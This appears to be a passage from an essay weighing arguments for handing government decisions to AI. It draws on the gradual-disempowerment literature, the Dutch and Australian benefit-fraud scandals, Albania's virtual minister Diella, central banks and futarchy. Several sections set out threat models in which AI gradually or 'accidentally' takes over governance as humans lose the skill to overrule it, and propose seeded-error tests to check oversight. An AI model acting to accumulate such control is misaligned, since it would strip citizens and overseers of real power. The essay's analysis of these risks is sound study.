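A supporter may answer that AI could also do this remaining work better, and perhaps it could. But letting AI set the agenda, rank the fields and draw the boundaries means letting it govern. The supporter would then have to defend AI rule directly, which arguing one task at a time was meant to avoid.

### How stable Amodei's line is

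Amodei would let AI carry out many tasks from start to finish but not govern. Castro observes that the AI industry is finding it increasingly hard to separate the question of which tasks AI should do from the question of whether it should govern. An exception Amodei makes suggests why. He would slow automation that threatens severe job losses, even if AI does each job well, and such losses come from many employers automating at once.

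A legislature can draw a fairly clear legal line between decisions that need a human vote and those an agency may automate. Bentham's Bulldog, who wants a handover, thinks even a gradual one would include identifiable decisions, because people would eventually have to give AIs control of the legal system. If so, opponents would have specific decisions to vote against.

Power can shift to an AI before any law changes. An AI might begin by forecasting the pension fund's balance, then draft three options for the minister, then recommend one, while the minister still signs. The Washington Times (2025) reports Altman's description of where this could lead. In his scenario, people rely on AI they can't really understand, and the models "kind of accidentally take over the world" without any malice. The scenario includes a president who can't do better than the AI but keeps the final say, which formally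 respects Amodei's line but protects very little.

Counting how often officials overrule the AI won't tell us whether this has happened, because a minister who accepts 400 recommendations out of 400 may have checked them all or none of them. A better test would be to slip in some recommendations with deliberate mistakes, as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. If ministers caught 15 mistakes out of 20 one year and 5 out of 20 a few years later, they would be losing the ability to overrule the AI, even if they kept the legal power to do so. The line can probably hold, but only if people keep checking the combined effect of the permitted tasks.

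### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is the best-known account of how small handovers add up. It argues that people control their institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because companies and governments need their work and so have to treat them tolerably well. As AI replaces human labour and thought, implicit control weakens, and explicit control may weaken with it.

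Suppose taxes on workers supply 60% of a government's revenue. A general strike that halves their earnings for a year would cost the government 30% of its income, so ministers have a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies pay most of the tax and workers supply only 10%, the same strike would cost the government only 5% of its income. The workers have then lost most of their bargaining power, even though nobody has repealed any of their rights.

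Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but its democratic institutions were already strong. The comparison suggests that a government can neglect its people once it stops needing them, though it won't necessarily do so.

The effects in different fields can also reinforce one another. People who lose their wages may turn to the state for support, and so depend on it more just as it comes to need them less. They may keep formal sovereignty but lose real influence, including the influence they would need to reverse this. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Wiblin in August 2025 that it could happen even if AIs faithfully followed their operators' goals. He put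 the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, which is his personal judgement and not a result from the paper.

### Critics and later work

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against the paper. He argues that even if nobody earns wages, some people will own the companies and machines, AI can invest their money, and governments can tax whatever AIs earn. Consumers with money can refuse culture that harms them. He also can't see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would all lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that a world where aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as one where a few people hold extreme power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

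These are good objections to the claim that all humans would lose power, but they do much less to defend the piecemeal argument for AI government. If a small group of owners and officials keeps control while everyone else loses it, the roofer has no more say over pensions than if a machine governed. Davidson agrees that this is a real risk and that it could happen without anyone trying to seize power.

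He suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, but that might not be enough. In a separate discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors argued that even fully aligned personal AI representatives wouldn't necessarily solve collective problems in people's favour. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to stop, or they might race to make irreversible threats. The author isn't certain, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, which nobody has good evidence about yet.

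Davidson's other main reply is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that accounts like Kulveit's include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. People notice changes, organise and fight back, and a technology can make something possible without forcing anyone to do it. The Dutch scandal supports this, since a government did fall. But it fell because ministers still depended on a parliament and on voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to weaken, and people have time to respond only while it is strong enough for a response to work.

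Later papers mostly develop the mechanism rather than test it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which officials come to see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more, so people keep their votes but lose the skills to contest decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that deferring to AI isn't in itself disempowering. The danger it describes is competition. Teams of people and AI could outperform people working alone, and the teams' work would then spread even if it reflected human values less well.

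*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A taxi passenger, for example, chooses the destination and leaves the steering to the driver. This works because the passenger can see where the taxi is going and tell the driver to stop.

### Refusing AI and taking power back

A patient can decline an AI's diagnosis and ask for a doctor, and a regulator can recall a faulty car. But a roofer who objects to an AI's pension law is still bound by it. To escape it, the roofer needs millions of other people to want the same change at about the same time, and a procedure for making that change.

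Handing work over to AI is easy to reverse while most people still do that work, but it gets harder as fewer of them do. Today a city can suspend its driverless taxis and people will drive instead. If nobody had driven for forty years, suspending the taxis would stop traffic.

Some evidence suggests that skills fade this way. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. When experienced doctors there worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The drop took only a few months, though the study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain part of it. Sorota describes something similar in offices, where the clerk who is supposed to overrule the machine rarely does, partly because "the clerk has forgotten how".

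A ministry can lose its skills by not replacing staff who leave. If it has 200 pension specialists and 8% of those remaining leave each year, about 87 will be left after ten years and 38 after twenty. Citizens may also need practice to keep their political skills. Sorota argues that when Mikhail Gorbachev opened up Soviet politics in the 1980s, many people struggled to take part constructively because they had lost the habit of debate and compromise. The Soviet Union had many other problems, so this example is only suggestive.

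*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that definition, disempowerment could be permanent even if people kept the legal right to take power back. For example, a constitutional convention of the kind Bentham's Bulldog proposes could vote to end AI rule but find nobody able to run the pension system.

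Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping power in human hands isn't obviously safer than giving it to AI with the option of taking it back, since people have kept harmful institutions in place for centuries. That is true, and slavery is reason enough to take it seriously. But taking power back from AI later would be harder than handing it over later, because people who stop governing lose the skill. Engineers can store a copy of an AI and run it fifty years later with its abilities intact. In that time, most of the people who once governed will have died, and their grandchildren will have to learn the job from books or from the AI. A country could slow this loss by having people run some towns and departments themselves, as pilots practise landing by hand. It would have to accept somewhat worse decisions there, which a strict duty to use the better decision-maker would forbid.

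### Elections as a kind of handover

Bentham's Bulldog describes representative democracy as "a form of handoff", because voters already let other people decide. Sorota, who fears handover, agrees that elections rest on deference, since citizens vote every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts. Many voters now have so little influence that they might not notice losing it.

However, an elected government's power expires on a fixed date unless voters renew it, so citizens can end it without a revolt. The opposition includes people who could take over the next day, many of them former ministers. Representatives also live under the laws they pass, and they need police officers, clerks and taxpayers to cooperate with them between elections. These protections have failed in some countries, but where they work, voters can take back the power they give their representatives.

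Bentham's Bulldog also compares handing power to AI with the way each generation passes power to the next without ever deciding to. But older people have no choice about dying, and they share power with their successors for decades first. The young also inherit the vote, so citizens still govern. After a handover to AI, the next generation would inherit only the power that the last one had kept.

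An elected AI with a four-year term would be much more like an ordinary representative, especially if people could stand against it. It would be less like one if the other candidates were all AIs too. Voters could then replace one AI with another, but to bring back human ministers they would need human candidates who had kept up the skills to do the job.

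## Sort real government decisions by these checks

Governments more often have to decide whether AI should take over one kind of decision that officials already make than whether to put an AI on the ballot, which few are likely to do soon. To help sort these decisions, the table applies five of the features that create a duty to defer to AI in driving and screening.

| Decision | Do people agree on the goal? | Can outsiders measure the result? | Does feedback come in time? | Does the standard stay stable? | Can people reverse it? |
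|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting interest rates | Mostly, once a legislature has set an inflation target | Inflation yes, the bank's part in it less so | After a year or two | Mostly, if a separate office measures prices | The rate within weeks, lost jobs often not |
| Flagging benefit fraud | Partly: people disagree about how many false accusations to accept | Only if investigators also check people the system didn't flag | Within months, if appeals work | Not if the agency's own suspicions define fraud | A flag yes, an eviction hardly |
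| Awarding public contracts | Partly: a low price competes with quality and local jobs | Price yes, corruption poorly | Months for office chairs, decades for bridges | Partly: bidders learn to suit the scoring | Easily before signing, at a cost afterwards |
| Rationing a scarce vaccine | Partly: some want to save the most lives, others the most years of life | Mostly | Within weeks | Mostly | Next week's doses yes, today's no |
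| Going to war | Rarely | Deaths roughly, the alternative not at all | Often after years | No: war aims change during the war | No |

Interest rates come closest to passing every check and war is furthest away. The first column matters most.

Vaccine allocation shows how much can depend on that column. Suppose 1,000 doses would prevent either 20 deaths among people in their eighties, who would each have lived another 7 years, or 8 deaths among bus drivers of about 60, who would each have lived another 22. Vaccinating the older group would save more lives (20 to 8), but vaccinating the drivers would save more years of life (176 to 140). An AI could get all these numbers right without showing which total matters.

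Once a government has chosen its goal, the case for deferring to AI forecasts is fairly strong, because hospital figures soon show whether they were right. In December 2020, Britain's chief medical officers delayed second doses of the Covid vaccines to as late as twelve weeks after the first, so that more people could have a first dose sooner. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine had tested a gap of three weeks. How much protection people would lose with a longer gap was a question of fact, and a proven forecaster would have been very useful in answering it.

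The decision to go to war fails nearly every check. In a half-serious 2017 article for *Wired*, Joshua Davis imagined an AI president in 2003 that read the intelligence on Iraq and decided against invading. An AI might have done so, but much of that intelligence wrongly indicated that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so an AI that trusted it would have started from the same mistake. The stated aims also shifted from disarming Iraq to building a democracy there, which changed what counted as success. An AI might still have forecast the occupation better than the planners did, so they would have had good reason to consult one.

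### Benefit fraud in the Netherlands and Australia

The Dutch tax administration used officials' past judgements as a proxy for fraud when it built a model to check claims for childcare benefit, a task that looks bounded because a claim is either honest or not. The model, in use from 2013, learned from applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It gave applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that the reviewing official couldn't see why a score was high.

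People and laws caused much of the harm. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. In 2014, investigators stopped payments to about 300 families because they had used the same childminding agency. A parliamentary committee called its December 2020 report "Unprecedented Injustice", and the cabinet resigned the next month. With a more accurate risk score, officials would have investigated fewer innocent families, but a parent with a missing receipt could still have had to repay the whole benefit.

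Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong without using machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, it compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with their yearly income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it often spread the yearly income evenly over the 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman had no work for the first half of the year and honestly claimed benefits. In the second half she earned A$26,000. Averaging her earnings over the year assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, so she appeared to have cheated in all 13. The agency demanded money back unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise. Officials had once investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its height the scheme sent about that many notices a week.

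In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

The department had received feedback years earlier. From 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging income couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal the rulings, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the formula in place, whereas *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

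To test a fraud model fairly, investigators would check a random sample of all claims, including those with low scores. Otherwise the agency would find fraud only among the claims it chose to investigate, and the results would seem to confirm the model. Officials would also keep paying claimants until someone had established the facts. If the model then found more fraud than experienced caseworkers did, with no more false accusations, the agency would have a duty to use it to decide which files to open first. Deciding who must repay is a separate question, because a high score isn't proof of fraud.

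Amsterdam tried something close to this in 2023, when it tested a model called Smart Check on real welfare applications. The model's designers had already worked to remove a bias against applicants without Dutch nationality. According to a 2025 account in *MIT Technology Review*, the model was instead biased against Dutch applicants in the pilot, and the city dropped it. The trial worked as it should, because the city found the fault before it relied on the system.

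### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government said it would hand over contract decisions to AI entirely. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar from the state's online services portal, as the world's first virtual minister. Its main task is to oversee public tenders by "independently and objectively assessing each submission", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", as quoted in Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026).

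No public evidence shows that Diella has decided any tenders. In February 2026, Shehu said it was still a chatbot, and an IT expert told her that nothing public showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that Diella would "eventually" help evaluate tenders.

The government's timetable is unclear. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October 2026, the economy minister promises AI in procurement within the autumn. The government's account, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the autumn of next year. The later date looks more likely, because in November Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system and that Diella was "being prepared" for it. Media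 and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, which carries the speech, adds that people will still make the decisions. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella soon.

Diella's legal position is also more modest than its title suggests. Fortune (2025) reported that the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote. But AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree under which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, so Albanians would know to hold him responsible if Diella recommended a bad contract.

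Prosecutors have accused the heads of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. By August 2026 authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors had not yet sent any of the accused to trial, and Diella's development wasn't among the suspect tenders. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

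Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If that is true, an AI that only scores bids could have ranked every bid correctly and still chosen among those that a criminal group had allowed to compete.

Corruption is also hard to measure. Rama said that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. That is encouraging, but the figure is only a proxy for corruption, and a cartel can improve it by submitting a second bid designed to lose. An AI could still help a great deal by searching thousands of contracts for companies that take turns winning. Investigators would then have to find out whether the pattern was a crime.

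Nobody had shown that Diella or the Dutch and Australian systems outperformed people, so the argument from better performance never applied to them, and their failures don't refute it. These cases show how handing over decisions can go wrong, such as through a bad proxy, an unlawful rule or a promise made before the system exists. A much better AI could avoid all of these problems.

### Compulsory consultation

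The mildest arrangement between ignoring an AI and obeying it is a duty to consult it, which the academic case defends. A legislature could enforce this duty by making ministers publish the AI's advice before they decide. Ministers would remain answerable to voters, and over the years the country would gain a public record of the AI's advice and the ministers' decisions.

Ministers might ignore the AI's advice. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often refused to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Ministers might also follow the advice too readily, because a minister who rejects it and fails will look reckless, while one who follows it and fails can blame the AI. Making ministers explain only their disagreements would strengthen that temptation, so it would be better to make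 them give reasons either way.

### Voters choose ends and specialists choose means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano goes further in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). He argues that citizens should choose the basic aims of their society, and that legislators and officials should work out how to achieve them. Few people have time to study pension funding, but most can form a view about how much the old and the young owe each other. Under this division of labour, an AI could take over much of the work of legislators and officials while citizens still chose the aims.

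Christiano recognizes that citizens need some assurance that the specialists are pursuing the citizens' aims. In a later essay, he relies partly on overlapping understanding to provide it. An economist's theory may be too hard for most voters, but other economists can check it, politicians with some training can follow those economists, and journalists can follow the politicians. A very capable AI's work may be too hard for any human specialist to check, so this process could fail at the first step.

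Ends and means are also hard to separate. Suppose voters ask for fewer burglaries at the lowest cost, and the AI finds that the cheapest way is to put a camera in every home. Voters hadn't mentioned privacy because nobody had proposed taking it away. They could add it to their aims now, but only if the specialists ask them. This division of labor works best when voters can revise their aims as they learn what each one would require them to give up.

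Someone also has to find out what the voters' aims are. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman discusses Jamie Susskind's idea of a "data democracy", in which a central system would infer what people want from their travel, purchases and online activity. Such data are much richer than a vote every few years. But Lechterman objects that doom-scrolling and impulse buying may reveal people's vices more than what they value. For example, a man who buys cigarettes every day may also vote to ban them.

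### Independent agencies

Central banks are the usual precedent for giving specialists the final say over a decision. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave roughly these reasons why Americans accept this for interest rates: the work is technical, its effects take a long time to appear, and fighting inflation hurts before it helps, which tempts politicians facing an election to put it off. He pointed out that much of tax policy is similar. He suggested that elected politicians could set the broad aims, such as how much more the rich should pay, and leave the details of the tax code to an independent agency.

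Britain made its central bank independent the same year. The government sets the target, currently 2% inflation, and a committee of nine sets the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. The evidence for such arrangements is decent. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no visible loss of growth. But voters who hate inflation may lead a country both to create an independent bank and to keep prices stable in other ways, so independence may not explain the whole difference.

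An AI could have the same kind of mandate, and interest rates are probably the best place to consider it. Even there, if an AI made the better choice in 60% of cases, proving it would take about 24 years, because the proof requires the 194 scored decisions calculated earlier and the British committee meets eight times a year. Judging the AI's inflation forecasts would take much less time.

The mandate also has to be precise. Suppose one policy would lead to 4% inflation and 4% unemployment, and another to 2.5% inflation and 6% unemployment. A central bank with only an inflation target should choose the second. Someone who thinks a point of unemployment is as bad as a point of inflation would choose the first, because its two rates add up to 8 rather than 8.5. American law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment without saying how to weigh them, so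 its officials choose some of the ends themselves. An AI in their place under the same law would too. Congress could avoid this by setting the weights, much as it could set a discount rate, but legislators often leave such choices vague because they can't agree.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson makes the most radical proposal of this kind in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Under his system, which he calls futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would choose the policies expected to raise it.

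Suppose parliament defines an index from 0 to 100, and someone proposes raising the pension age to 68. One market trades a contract that pays €1 for each point of the index ten years from now, but only if the proposal passes. A second market trades the same contract, but it pays only if the proposal fails. The organisers cancel all trades in the market whose condition isn't met and return the money. If the price settles at €62 in the first market and €60 in the second, traders expect the reform to add about two points, so it becomes law.

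A trader who thinks the true figure under the reform is 64 can buy at €62 and expect to make €2. People who know something therefore have a reason to act on it, and people who are only guessing lose money. Under other arrangements for expert rule, it is hard to tell whom to trust, and this could solve that problem. Nobody would have to certify an AI as the best forecaster, because if it was, it would make money and move the prices, and anyone who disagreed could bet against it.

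But the prices might mislead, because they forecast what will happen if a reform is adopted, which can differ from what the reform would cause. Hanson's rule reduces this problem by basing the decision on market prices, but traders could still suspect that the decision will reflect news they haven't heard yet. One remedy is to decide a few proposals by lottery and pay out only on bets about those proposals, although few parliaments would agree to choose a pension age that way. Ten years is also a long time to leave money in a bet, so the markets most relevant to pensions might attract few traders.

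The index causes more trouble. If parliament left out loneliness, the markets would approve any policy that raised the score by making people lonelier, in line with Goodhart's law. Representatives would also fight over every weight in the index, since a small change could decide hundreds of later policies. That may be an improvement, because they would be arguing openly about goals. But a legislature that can't agree on a pension age seems unlikely to agree on a single number for national welfare.

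All these arrangements let people set the basic aims. Lechterman argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would eventually have to give up even this control. If an AI could reliably achieve those results better by using its own judgement of justice and the common good, letting it decide would become "a moral obligation". This does follow if only results matter, but people who also value a society's autonomy, as Slater does, need not accept it.

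### What the public would let AI decide

Surveys can show which arrangements people might accept, but not who has a right to govern. The best-known figures date from 2021, when researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI. Lechterman reports that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians this way, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. The question described an AI with access to people's data, and respondents had never used anything like today's chatbots. The survey averaged about 250 people per country, so national figures could easily be off by six percentage points.

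In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in a list of activities. About 70% accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, and slightly more accepted one in weather forecasting. Most rejected any role in decisions about how to govern the country.

People were more willing to let AI look for facts than set a country's direction, which roughly matches the table. But "a role" could mean anything from drafting a memo to having the final say. Someone who wants AI to search for benefit fraud may be picturing a list of files for an investigator to check, and might answer differently about a system that sends repayment demands.
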